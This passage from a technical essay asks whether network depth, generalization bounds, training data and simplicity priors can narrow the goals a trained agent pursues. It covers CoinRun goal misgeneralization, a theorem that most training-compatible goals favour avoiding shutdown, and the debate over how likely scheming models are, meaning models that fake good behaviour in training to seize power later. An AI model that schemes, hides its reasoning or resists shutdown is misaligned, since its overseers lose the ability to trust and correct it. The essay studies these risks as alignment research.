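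These steps are elementary operations, most of which we would not call reasoning. The figures rule out very long hidden calculations but still allow a great deal of hidden computation. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, finds that a related measure mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in open-weight models.

Another approach is to block the chain of thought and see what a model can still do. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tests 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks that include mathematics, coding and reasoning about scheming. The researchers rate the questions partly by how long they take people to solve. The result is a lower limit on hidden reasoning, because a better prompt might bring out more. It's also more useful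 for judging goals than the number of additions a model can do in a row, because it concerns tasks we recognise.

### Storing, recognising and planning

To pursue a goal, a network has to store it, recognise whether a situation satisfies it, and choose actions that achieve it. Depth affects these abilities differently.

Suppose an agent should report "in order" only when five boxes are back in their starting order. It can't see the boxes, but it gets a log of every swap. Storing the goal takes about 7 bits, because five boxes have only 120 possible orders. Depth doesn't limit whether a network can store this goal, since even a two-layer network could hold it in its parameters.

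Recognising that the boxes are in order is harder. If the log has 1,000 swaps, the agent has to work out their combined effect, but the eight-layer networks in He and colleagues' experiments could follow only about 110 rearrangements. We can be fairly confident that a similar network, answering in a single pass, won't report correctly on all such logs. This rules out the candidate "it reports correctly whenever the boxes are in order". But if we gave the same agent a photograph of the boxes, it could recognise the right order at once. So limited depth can prevent a network from reliably pursuing a goal from particular inputs without ruling out the goal in general.

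An approximation that needs little depth could remain possible. Suppose that in training, workers either undo all their swaps in reverse order or forget to undo exactly one. The boxes are then in order exactly when the total number of swaps is even. An agent that reports "in order" for every even number would make no mistakes in training, and counting takes very little depth. But if the log consists of a swap of the first two boxes followed by a swap of the second and third, this agent wrongly reports "in order". The depth limit would have helped us rule out the intended goal but not this approximation.

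A chain of thought makes the intended goal possible again, because the agent can write the order of the boxes after each swap and compare the last line with the starting order. He and colleagues prove that a shallow circuit can compute the answer from the question and the finished chain at least as accurately as the model does, so the long serial work has to happen in the chain. An evaluator could then erase the chain and check whether the agent stops reporting correctly. But the theorems would hold even if the chain were unreadable or misrepresented the model's reasons.

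An agent in a maze may recognise a coin but be unable to work out which corridor leads to it. Suppose a ten-layer agent has a map and can look 129 steps ahead, as in Ma and Sojoudi's construction. If the coin is 200 steps down one of two corridors, both look equally good to the agent, and a wrong turn is no evidence that it doesn't want the coin. An evaluator who ignores this could rule out the agent's true goal. The wasp in the sugar-water trap raised the same problem, and knowing the limit on look-ahead at least helps us predict when it will occur.

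An agent can also get extra depth from its surroundings. When it walks down a corridor and looks again, the new view serves the same purpose as a written note. Splitting a task between several calls to a model has a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues gave eight open-weight language models tasks with tool calls nested eight levels deep. Accuracy was between 0.01 and 0.15 when a model handled all the levels at once, and between 0.43 and 0.99 when it handled one level per call.

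Training can do some of the planning in advance too. The network that chooses moves in AlphaGo doesn't look ahead, but its parameters reflect many games, and its moves still serve the goal of winning. A network could pursue a distant goal in the same way, by habit, in situations similar to those it trained on.

The depth limit therefore rules out few of the goals on the short lists based on a network's own concepts. A goal that consists of a single concept the network already detects in one pass, such as a coin, needs no extra depth. Combining five such concepts takes a few more gates. The goal "get the coin in every level except level 7,412" also remains possible, because a shallow circuit can easily compare two numbers. The limit mainly prevents a network from reliably pursuing goals like the one about prime numbers in a single pass, and few people were worried about such goals.

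### Whether training penalises slow goals

Even if a network is deep enough for a goal, training might favour goals that need less reasoning. Carlsmith discusses this in connection with schemers. A schemer has to work out that doing its task well serves its real goal, while a model that wants to do the task can skip that reasoning. If training favours speed, the schemer is at a disadvantage.

But a forward pass takes the same time whatever the network computes, so training doesn't reward finishing early. The extra reasoning hurts performance only if it uses capacity that the task needs. In the experiments without a chain, going from two layers to four raised the number of rearrangements a network could follow from about 8 to about 30. A network that had to use one layer for other reasoning might therefore follow only about half as many. It would do worse on the longest sequences but not on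 short ones. Its performance might not drop at all if other units in the same layers could do the extra reasoning in parallel.

Reasoning about its motives in writing puts a schemer at a more direct disadvantage, especially if developers penalise long answers. If it uses 20 tokens of a 2,000-token chain this way, that is 1% of the total. It could also work out once that it should cooperate during training and store the conclusion, which would avoid most of the slowdown but use a small number of parameters.

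Carlsmith counts the extra reasoning that schemers must do against them, but suspects that it may take little computation in absolute terms. That seems right for models that already do a lot of reasoning on each task. The extra computation could matter more early in training or in small networks, where spare capacity is scarce. In either case, it would make schemers less likely but wouldn't rule them out.

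A preference for speed wouldn't always favour the intended goal, either. In CoinRun, an agent whose goal is to reach the coin has to find it on the screen and work out a route, while an agent whose goal is to move right can ignore the coin. Any pressure to save computation would have pushed the agent towards moving right, which wasn't the goal its designers wanted.

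## What training data rules out and what it leaves

The limits described so far apply before training. A modest amount of training data can then rule out a very large number of candidate goals, but those that remain may still call for different behavior in situations that training never included.

### How many examples a list needs

Suppose we have a finite list H of |H| candidate goals, and each training example is an independent random draw from the same source. A candidate errs on an example if a network pursuing it would act wrongly there. The earlier calculation for descriptions of up to 1,000 bits works for any such list. The chance that some candidate with an error rate above ε fits all m examples is less than |H| (1 − ε)^m, which is at most |H| e^(−εm). This is at most δ if

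m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With that many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every remaining candidate errs on at most a fraction ε of situations like those in training. The table uses ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, so we can be 99% confident that none of them errs on more than one in a thousand such situations.

| Candidates | How many | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Single concepts from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 10^4 | 14,000 |
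| Concepts that a large model might point to | 2^50 | 39,000 |
| Descriptions of up to 1,000 bits | 2^1,001 | 700,000 |
| Files that a billion parameters can store, at 3.6 bits each | 2^(3.6 × 10^9) | 2.5 trillion |
| Settings of a billion 16-bit parameters | 2^(1.6 × 10^10) | 11 trillion |

The number of examples needed depends on the logarithm of the list's length, so squaring the number of candidates doesn't quite double it. Ordinary training provides enough examples for the shorter lists. Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agent on 100,000 levels, which is enough for a list of 2^137 candidates at the same settings. A billion-parameter language model trained on 20 tokens per parameter doesn't get enough examples for the last two rows, because it sees only 20 billion tokens and neighbouring tokens aren't independent.

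The formula covers only candidates that make no errors in training, and real networks make some. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, give the standard version for that case. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true loss ≤ training loss + Δ √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m].

Here Δ is the range of possible losses and P(h) is the prior of candidate h, which we must choose before looking at the data. If all candidates have equal priors, ln(1/P(h)) is just ln|H|. The square root makes this guarantee much weaker. For 2^50 candidates, 39,000 examples now ensure only that the true error rate is within about 2.2 percentage points of the training error rate, and reducing that to 0.1 points takes about 20 million examples. But this bound lets us give candidates with short descriptions a higher prior, which tightens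 their guarantee.

### Guarantees for language models

A generalization bound limits a model's error on new data, and researchers call it vacuous if it guarantees nothing better than random guessing. For a long time, all generalization bounds for large language models were vacuous. If each document counts as one example, a modern model has hundreds of times more parameters than examples. The first non-vacuous bounds applied only to versions of GPT-2 compressed so heavily that they wrote ungrammatical text.

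Lotfi and colleagues made progress by counting tokens instead of documents as data points. Tokens depend on the text before them, so the proof compares each token's loss with the loss expected given that text. Using a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens and models compressed to between 2 and 4 bits per parameter, they obtained non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which writes fluent text.

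*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) tightened the bound by accounting for how much the loss varies from token to token. Its example of a typical case has a vocabulary of 50,000, 20 training tokens per parameter and 3 bits per parameter after compression. In that case, the bound guarantees that the true loss is at most about 1.8 nats per token above the training loss, which is about 2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

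The best current bounds come from Qiu and colleagues, whose code uses only about 1 bit per parameter. Using that figure in the same calculation reduces the gap to about 0.7 nats. The table converts these losses into the geometric average of the probabilities the model gives to the actual next token.

| | Loss in nats | Typical probability of the actual next token |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 2.0 | 14% |
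| Guarantee at 1 bit per parameter | 2.7 | 7% |
| Guarantee at 3 bits per parameter | 3.8 | 2% |
| Random guessing | 10.8 | 0.002% |

Qiu and colleagues find that the guaranteed gap, which applies to the student network and not the teacher, shrinks as models and their training data grow together. Repeating the same data doesn't help in the same way. When they trained a model for several passes over the same 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling but the code grew faster, and the bound was tightest after about one pass.

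Two other papers reduce the count by grouping networks or describing them differently. One of them, *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (Eamaz and Soltanalian, 2026), adds together the priors of all versions of a network that have the same loss on every input in a chosen set. An experiment covered all 39,366 versions of a network with nine parameters. Specifying one version takes 15.3 bits, but ten versions behaved identically, so specifying their shared behaviour takes only 11.9 bits. For full language models, the method gives tighter bounds than lossless compression of the parameters.

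*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts sets of internal concepts instead of parameter settings, and adds a penalty for whatever those concepts don't capture. If a model uses at most 100 concepts out of 10,000, ln|H| is at most about 560, compared with 11 billion for a billion 16-bit parameters.

These bounds are impressive as explanations of why large models work on new text, but they do little to narrow down a model's goals, partly because they limit only average loss. If a rival goal affects one token in a million and adds 10 nats to the loss there, the model's average loss rises by 0.00001 nats, which is tiny compared with a gap of 0.7.

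The other reason is that the guarantees depend on where the examples came from. Lotfi and colleagues explain that their bound covers new continuations of the contexts seen in training, but not different contexts. They also find weaker guarantees for the versions of LLaMA fine-tuned for conversation. Grouping networks by behaviour has a similar limitation. If the chosen inputs are ordinary CoinRun levels, the bound can get tighter by putting a perfect coin-seeker in the same group as a network that always runs to the end, even though we want to tell their goals apart.

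### Goals that fit all the training data

A goal is training-compatible if, in every state the trained agent visited during training, the agent's action is the best one for that goal. Krakovna and Kramar prove that, under certain assumptions, most of these goals lead the agent to avoid being shut down.

The theorem concerns a new situation in which one action shuts the agent down and the others let it continue. It starts from the fact that the agent received no rewards from states it didn't visit during training. A training-compatible goal therefore stays training-compatible if we swap the rewards of two such states.

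This step seems to need the extra condition that the agent couldn't have reached those states during training. Otherwise, the swap could give unvisited states rewards that make going there worthwhile, which would violate the restriction that Skalse and colleagues found. Krakovna and Kramar assume only the reverse, that the agent can't get from the new situation back to the states it visited in training. Both conditions hold in CoinRun because the agent can't move in either direction between a training level and a level with the coin elsewhere.

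An agent can enter the shutdown state only once but can return to some other states repeatedly. Let V be the expected number of visits to one of these recurrent states, with later visits discounted. If the agent cares enough about the future, V is greater than 1. Let the shutdown state have reward a and the recurrent state reward b, neither of them negative. If shutting down is optimal, then a ≥ Vb, so a is greater than b (ignoring ties at zero). After we swap the two rewards, shutting down earns only b, while visiting the recurrent state earns Va, so the agent does better by avoiding shutdown.

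With n recurrent states to choose from, every goal that favours shutdown can be turned into n goals that don't. We never count the same goal twice, because the state that received the shutdown reward now has the highest reward of the n, which tells us which swap to undo. For every goal that accepts shutdown, there are therefore at least n that avoid it, and the share that avoid it is at least

n/(n + 1).

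Suppose there are nine recurrent states (n = 9) and one shutdown state, and each goal gives a reward of 1 to one of these ten states and 0 to the others. There are ten such goals. The agent accepts shutdown only under the goal that rewards the shutdown state, so nine of the ten goals lead it to avoid shutdown.

The share can also be higher. Suppose the ten states have the rewards 1 to 10 in some order, the discount is 0.9, and the agent can go straight to any recurrent state and stay there. Staying in a state is then worth 10 times its reward, since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Even if shutdown has the reward of 10, staying in the state with a reward of 9 earns 90, so the agent would not accept shutdown under any of the 3,628,800 possible orders.

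Krakovna and Kramar turn this share into a probability by assuming that the agent learns a goal and that training in effect picks it uniformly at random from the training-compatible set. They also assume finitely many states and actions, nonnegative rewards, a discount factor close enough to 1, and no way to return from the new situation to the training states.

It would be enough to assume that every ordering of the unvisited states' rewards is equally likely, which is a weaker assumption than a uniform draw. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) calls a distribution over goals symmetric if rearranging the values of outcomes never changes how likely a goal is, and uses such a distribution to represent complete ignorance about what an agent wants. Whether either assumption suits a trained network depends on how much weight each goal should get.

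The theorem also needs the list to contain every goal that the swaps produce. A list of goals such as "get the coin", with one for each of the network's 10,000 concepts, usually doesn't contain them all. If we swap the rewards of the shutdown state and one other state, the result is "get the coin, but treat these two states as if they were each other", which isn't on the list. The theorem then allows any share of the listed goals to avoid shutdown, from none to all.

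Tarsney objects more broadly that theorems of this kind give only limited support to the claim that agents with almost any goal will seek power, because the theorems assume that agents add up discounted rewards over time and face particular kinds of situations. David Thorstad and Dmitri Gallow have also criticised the case for that claim. Tarsney thinks the claim is partly right, but proves that we often can't rank an agent's options by how much power they offer without knowing something about its goals.

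The first step of the theorem is much harder to dispute than its conclusion. If the agent can't reach a state during training, no amount of training data from the same source can determine that state's reward. From a list of 2^137 candidate goals, the 100,000 CoinRun levels could eliminate nearly every one that does badly on ordinary levels and still leave "reach the end of the level" on the list.

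### Moving some of the coins

Training data can separate these goals if it includes levels where they conflict. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, varying the percentage of levels in which the coin was placed at random. With random placement in 2% of levels, the agent ran past the coin to the end far less often in tests, and larger percentages reduced this further. Even the agent that had always seen the coin at the end missed it slightly less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have had a small influence on that agent.

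Placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels provides enough evidence to rule out the goal "reach the end of the level." A random sample of 228 levels has a 99% chance of including at least one with a randomly placed coin, and 100,000 levels would include about 2,000. But training adjusts parameters to improve average performance rather than eliminating every goal that conflicts with the data. An agent that ignores the coin loses very little on average if the coin is nearly always at the end.

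Abdel Sadek and colleagues make this precise with a theorem. Suppose an agent scores between 0 and 1 on each level, a fraction α of the levels distinguish the intended goal from a rival, and training stops once the agent's average score is within ε of the best possible. An agent that pursues the rival goal loses at most 1 on each of the distinguishing levels and nothing on the rest, so its average is at most α below the best. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop with an agent that pursues the rival goal on every level. For example, training that stops within 3% of the best possible score might never correct a mistake that shows up in 2% of levels. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how likely it is.

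Experiments with a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze tested how large α has to be in practice. In one, the mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, it kept going to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the levels. A maze where the mouse had to open chests with keys also required about 10%. In the third, the cheese was usually on a dish, and separating the cheese from the dish in 1% of levels was enough.

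An alternative is to train on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training comes within ε of minimising this worst shortfall, the agent stays within ε of the best possible average on any mix of the available levels. In the maze with cheese in the corner, every version of this method worked when only 1% of the levels separated the goals. One version, which could create such levels by editing others, succeeded even when the original training set had none.

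The method still has to estimate the best possible result in each level, and poor estimates made one version do worse than ordinary training in the maze with keys. It also needs the right reward in the levels it chooses. That requirement is reasonable for cheese in a maze, but much harder to meet for a language model in a situation its developers never considered.

An agent may need to see the coin or cheese in a wider range of places in some games than in others before it learns to pursue the object rather than the location. *coinrun videos* shows an agent that was trained with the coin anywhere in the right-hand 20% of each level and then collected it wherever it was. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese in a region around the top right corner of a maze and gradually enlarged that region. Their agent kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

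The same training data can even leave one agent with two goals. In the CoinRun agent, one part chooses actions and another, called the critic, estimates how much reward lies ahead. Both are built on a shared network. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, and seeing a coin made no clear difference. But when the agent could pass through the end wall, the part that chooses actions took it through in all 114 cases where it got that far. An evaluator who tested only the critic would have found support for the goal "go to the wall" and wrongly predicted the agent's behaviour.

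### How many bits training can write

Training signals also differ in how much information they can supply about which goal to learn. A CoinRun episode gives a reward of either 10 or 0, which carries at most one bit. If the agent already succeeds 99% of the time, the reward is mostly predictable and carries only about 0.08 bits on average. A language model learning to predict text can get much more, up to 16.6 bits per token with a vocabulary of 100,000, though not all of this information is about goals.

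Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much useful information a model absorbs during fine-tuning, meaning further training on a narrower task. Their measure is like the prequential regret, except that it subtracts the bits the finished model would need for n new labels instead of the n training labels:

excess description length = bits for the training labels − n × (average bits per new label).

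Suppose the code for 1,000 training labels takes 300 bits, and the finished model needs 0.1 bits for each new label. At that rate, 1,000 labels would take 100 bits, so the excess description length is 300 − 100 = 200 bits. If the labels are instead chosen at random from ten options, each takes about 3.3 bits both during training and afterwards, so the excess is about zero even if the model memorises all the training labels.

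A single example can sometimes rule out all but one of the rules a learner is considering. Donoway and colleagues describe a learner that considers m rules equally likely and then sees an example that only one of them predicted, which removes log2 m bits of uncertainty. With 1,024 rules, that is 10 bits, even if the label is just yes or no. They calculate that such an example adds no more to the excess description length than the label's entropy, which is at most one bit here.

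That limit seems right only as an average. If just one of the 1,024 rules predicts "yes", the learner gives that answer a probability of 1/1,024, so encoding it takes 10 bits. But the answer is usually "no", which removes about 0.001 bits of uncertainty, so the average is about 0.01 bits. A label can't share more information with the rule than the label's own entropy, although Donoway and colleagues write that it can. A yes-or-no label can therefore remove at most one bit on average, but with 2^50 equally likely candidates, that one bit can eliminate about 560 trillion of them.

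Richer labels can carry more information, up to about 330 bits for a written answer of 20 tokens. Donoway and colleagues point out that "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" could all be correct responses to "What is 2 + 2?", and one sample answer may be enough to show which kind is wanted. If the model already has the relevant ability and only needs to learn when to use it, one or a few such answers can greatly change its behaviour.

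Donoway and colleagues call this elicitation, as opposed to teaching a model something new. In their experiments, small adapters began to do worse than full fine-tuning when they had to absorb more than about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter for elicitation, or more than about 1 bit for teaching. Teaching a model a skill such as multiplication first made learning a later task that used the skill behave like elicitation, and reduced the information that task needed by a factor of 10 to 100. These results cover only supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from example answers. They leave reinforcement learning to future work.

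Even the lower range is large compared with the number of bits needed to describe a short goal. For an adapter with 550,000 parameters, 0.01 bits per parameter comes to 5,500 bits, over a hundred times the 50 bits needed to single out one of 2^50 concepts. And a low excess description length doesn't mean the model learned nothing important. If a rule applies to one input in a million and saves 10 bits each time, learning it reduces the average by only 0.00001 bits per example. A rival goal that affects behaviour just as rarely could have almost no effect on this measure.

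### Why few bits can still leave many goals

When fine-tuning supplies only a few bits, it limits the number of possible goals in one sense. If the starting network, the training levels and every random choice are fixed, so that only the rewards can vary, then 20 yes-or-no rewards can lead to at most 2^20 different networks, or about a million.

But this is a count of networks, and we don't know which goal each of them has. If nobody fine-tunes the model, there is only one possible network, but as far as we know its goal might be any of the 2^50 concepts it learned in pretraining, the initial training on a huge amount of text. Fine-tuning with 20 bits turns it into one of about a million networks, and we may know just as little about the goal of each.

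Pretraining also reduces the information needed to select a complicated goal. Teaching a network what the head of a company wants could take a great deal of data. Once the network has that concept, a few bits might be enough to make it the goal, or to select "whatever makes the head of the company press the approval button" instead. If both goals lead to the same answers on every fine-tuning example, those examples provide no information about which one the network learned.

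The number of bits of feedback in fine-tuning would usefully limit the possible goals if we knew the starting network's goal and how each possible sequence of rewards would change it. With 20 bits of feedback, we could then list at most about a million candidate goals, and if each test halved the list, 20 tests would be enough to find the right one.

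## Weighing goals instead of counting them

An endless list of rival goals matters little if their total weight is small. Earlier, we arbitrarily gave half the weight to one exception, a quarter to the next, and so on. A less arbitrary rule is to weight goals by description length, halving a goal's weight for each extra bit in its description.

Compared with "get the coin", the goal "get the coin in every level except level k" needs a longer description, with c extra bits for the word "except" and some more for the number k. There are 8,192 numbers of 13 bits, and each of those goals weighs 2^−(c+13) as much as the plain goal, so together they weigh 2^−c as much. To allow numbers of any length, we need a code in which a reader can tell where each number ends. In any such code the weights of all the numbers add up to at most 1, so the whole infinite family still weighs at most 2^−c as much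 as the plain goal. If c is 10, that is 1/1,024, and the formula s/(s + u) gives "get the coin" a probability of at least 99.9% against this family before we test any exceptions.

But a rule for assigning weights is a claim about which goals training tends to produce, and that claim could be false. The weights also depend on the language. With the 5,000-bit interpreter from the earlier example, a goal's weight could change by a factor of up to 2^5,000.

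### Where to put the weight

Suppose an agent chooses between a left door and a right door, with a coin behind one of them. In training the coin is always on the right, and the agent learns to go right. We then move the coin to the left and ask how likely the agent is to follow it. If we treat every candidate that fits the training data as equally likely, the answer depends on what the candidates are.

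If we count goals as behaviours, there are two, because training determines what the agent does when the coin is on the right but not when it is on the left. If both are equally likely, the chance that the agent follows the coin is 1/2.

If the goals are reward functions, we can say the agent gets c for the coin, l for the left door and r for the right door, with each number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Going right in training is best if c + r > l, which holds for 5/6 of reward functions because l exceeds c + r with probability 1/6. Following the coin to the left is best if c + l > r. Both conditions hold for 2/3 of reward functions, so following the coin is best for (2/3)/(5/6) = 4/5 of those that fit the training data.

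Suppose the agent is a single unit that goes right when wx + b is positive and left otherwise, where x is 1 if the coin is on the right and 0 if it is on the left. We draw the parameters w and b uniformly at random between −1 and 1. The coin is always on the right in training, so the agent fits the training data when w + b is positive. When the coin is on the left, wx + b equals b, so the agent goes toward the coin only if b is negative. b is negative in 1/4 of the settings that fit the training data.

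| What we treat as equally likely | Chance that the agent follows the coin |
|---|---|
| Reward functions | 4/5 |
| Behaviours | 1/2 |
| Parameters | 1/4 |

The answer can change even within one of these spaces. If x is −1 instead of 0 when the coin is on the left, the answer for parameters rises to 1/2. If the reward function has a separate number for each of the four outcomes (left or right, with or without the coin), the answer for rewards falls to 1/2.

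*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, makes the same point with a puzzle known as Bertrand's paradox. In the puzzle, an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circle, and we draw a random chord, which is a straight line between two points on the circle. The chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle has no definite value until we know how the chord will be chosen. It is 1/3 if we choose the chord's ends at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a random radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random inside the circle.

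A commenter objected that almost any reasonable way of spreading the weight gives a tiny share to goals that are friendly to humans. The post's author replied that this is another counting argument, applied to ways of spreading the weight instead of to goals. The author added that perhaps only a minute fraction of the DNA that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet evolution has produced many such animals with legs. This seems a fair reply to anyone who relies only on the count, although it gives no reason to expect friendly goals.

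For a neural network, it makes more sense to put the weights on parameters than on reward functions. Engineers draw the starting parameters at random from a known distribution, while the random draw of a reward function is only an assumption of the theorem about shutdown. But training then changes the parameters, so the starting distribution describes only part of the process that produces the trained network.

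### The dispute over counting schemers

The best-known argument of this kind concerns schemers, models that behave well in training to gain power later. Carlsmith imagines a model rewarded for collecting gold coins. To do well without scheming, the model has to value gold coins, reward, or something very closely correlated with them. A schemer could value paperclips, staples or happiness, provided it cares about the long run and scheming is a good way to gain power. Far more goals therefore fit scheming, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

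Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doubts its last step, which treats training as equally likely to select any model. Similarly, if we don't know whether Bob prefers Mexican or Chinese food, it isn't clear how much our guess about where he'll eat should depend on his area having ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Carlsmith finds a deliberately hazy version of the argument more persuasive. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a strong reason to think training avoids it. Carlsmith admits this version is "unprincipled and informal", and that an infinite space of goals calls for a measure instead of a count.

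Carlsmith also shows how training could overcome a very lopsided count. Suppose there are 2^100 scheming goals for every non-scheming goal. If each step of training can halve the set of goals, 100 extra steps are enough to cancel those odds, and a large training run might have more than a million. This works only if something in training favours models that don't scheme. If both kinds of model give the same answers, the data can't separate them, and any advantage for the non-schemers would have to come from something else, such as not needing the extra reasoning that scheming requires.

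Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject counting arguments because the same reasoning would falsely predict that training produces networks that memorise their training data instead of generalising. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that memorises can do anything on new data, so there are more ways to memorise than to generalise.

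One example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. If the network is trained on 992 problems, about 10^430,096,561 functions fit all of them. A rough calculation shows that only about one in 10^185,000,000 of these functions gets more than half of the remaining problems right. Yet real networks do learn to add pairs of numbers that weren't in their training data.

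Networks can also compute the functions that generalise badly. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who added a term to the training objective that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of examples. The resulting "poisoned" networks got nearly perfect scores on the training data but did no better than chance on new data. In one case, ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on new data even though many nearby networks scored below 53%, where chance is 50%.

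Belrose and Pope criticise the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility equal probability when we have no reason to favour any. Some philosophers would keep a restricted version that applies only to whatever explains everything else. If a model had a separate goal slot that explained its behaviour, that version might let us spread probability evenly over goals but not over behaviours. Belrose and Pope reply that training is unlikely to produce such a slot, because a network usually does better if it specialises in its task. In their view, a goal is mostly a convenient description of behaviour.

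Critics responded that the parody rests on counting the wrong things. One commenter on the essay pointed out that simpler functions correspond to more networks. Suppose a network has 1,000 bits of parameters. If a function fixes 100 of those bits and leaves the rest free, 2^900 settings compute it, but if it fixes 900 bits, only 2^100 do. Counting parameter settings or programs therefore gives simple functions most of the weight, so we should expect networks to generalise.

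Steven Byrnes, another commenter, argues that counting and simplicity are equivalent when we count this way. "The goal is aardvarks", "the goal is abacuses" and so on make up a much longer list than "the goal is helpfulness". In terms of simplicity, "the goal is" followed by arbitrary bits takes less to specify than "the goal is helpfulness". The arithmetic is the same as for the coin goals with exceptions.

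Another commenter asked what counting adds once we have assigned weights. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible value for its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the true value is close to 0.6. This seems a fair objection to the word "counting". But we still have to add up the weights of a family's members, and a large family of goals with small weights can outweigh a single goal with a large one.

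Belrose and Byrnes disagree less than the essay's title suggests. Belrose accepts that simplicity is relevant to neural networks when it is defined by the distribution over functions we get from drawing a network's parameters at random, but sees no relevance in arguments about infinitely long bit strings. Byrnes accepts that deception takes extra computation, which is some evidence against it. He also agrees that we can learn next to nothing about scheming from counting if a model isn't capable of scheming, and he thinks CoinRun agents are far from capable of it.

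Estimates of how likely scheming is still differ widely. Carlsmith estimates about a 25% chance that standard training methods would produce a schemer, assuming that the model has goals and understands its situation. Belrose and Pope suggest a chance of 0.1% or less that schemers will arise spontaneously in future AI systems, without making the same assumptions.

The parody seems decisive against giving every function equal weight, but it is much less informative about schemers. A network that has only memorised its training data fails on ordinary new problems, whereas a schemer would get them right, as an honest model would. The fact that networks generalise therefore doesn't favour either the schemer or the honest model.

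CoinRun provides more relevant evidence about odd goals in general. One commenter on the essay notes that when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in a small percentage of levels, the agent could have learned any of an astronomical number of strange rules that fit those levels, but it mostly went for the coin. So goals like "get the coin in every level except level k" seem to have little weight in practice, at least for small agents that can't scheme.

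### Whether simple functions fill more of parameter space

The agent with two doors shows how simple behaviours can occupy more of parameter space than complex ones. Before any training, the agent always goes right for 3/8 of the possible parameter settings and always goes left for another 3/8. It follows the coin for 1/8 and avoids it for 1/8. Each behaviour that ignores the coin therefore has three times the weight of each behaviour that depends on it.

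We can use these shares instead of the length of a list. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes guess and check, a procedure that draws parameters at random until a network fits the training data. If a function has a share p of parameter space, we need about 1/p draws on average to find it, as if we were searching a list of 1/p equally likely functions. The number of training examples we need grows with the logarithm of 1/p. For always going right, log2(1/p) is about 1.4 bits, and for following the coin it is 3 bits.

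Studies of larger networks find a similar bias towards simplicity. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reports that when parameters are drawn at random, some functions are many orders of magnitude more likely than others, and the likely ones tend to be simple. Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, also found that networks with random parameters are far from random functions. But a comment in *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* explains that "simple" has a narrower meaning here than in Kolmogorov complexity, because only some ways of compressing a function make it fill more of parameter space. For instance, a very short program can generate the digits of π, but they don't necessarily fill much of a network's parameter space.

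An initial preference for simple functions matters only if it survives training. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) compared how often training reaches a given function with how often random sampling would, counting only functions that fit the training data. The two probabilities were strongly correlated across a range of networks and datasets. The paper concludes that networks generalise mainly because of the preference built into parameter space, rather than a special property of the training method. However, it estimated the sampling probabilities using an approximation based on infinitely wide networks, and Pakman and colleagues warn that such approximations don't directly apply to real networks.

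Training and random sampling can give different results even for our small agent. Suppose we train it by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges each parameter in the direction that improves the result. With the coin on the right, x is 1, so every step raises w and b equally. If training stops as soon as the agent goes right, 3/8 of the starting points lead to an agent that follows the coin, compared with 1/4 for random sampling. If training continues to make the agent more confident, b eventually becomes positive from every starting point, and no agent follows the coin.

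The volume hypothesis is the idea that networks generalise because good solutions fill most of the available space. Pakman and colleagues describe two tests of it that seemed to conflict. Peleg and Hein (2024) found networks by guess and check, using up to 32 training examples and two categories, and these networks did worse on new data than trained ones. Yang and colleagues (2026) used a method from molecular physics and much more data. In many cases, the most common networks that fit the data did at least as well as trained ones.

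Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference. They studied small image classifiers with between 76,000 and 152,000 parameters, each of which could be only +1 or −1. Guess and check would have taken far too long, so they used a random walk through the possible networks, though some runs still took more than three weeks. Whenever the walk reached a combination of training and test accuracy, the program made returning to that combination less likely. By the time the walk was visiting all combinations about equally often, the program had reduced the odds of the common ones the most, and the size of each reduction showed how many networks had that combination.

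The table gives their results for the basic network. The middle columns show accuracy on new images for the most common kind of network that fits all the training images and for a network trained by gradient descent.

| Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 handwritten digits | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 handwritten digits | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
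| 600 handwritten digits | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| 30 items of clothing | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| 300 items of clothing | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| 600 items of clothing | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

The gap generally shrank as the training set grew, but for a deeper network trained on digits, it rose from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images. The experiments make it plausible that volume matters more when there is more data, but 600 images is a tiny training set, and parameters in ordinary networks can take many more than two values.

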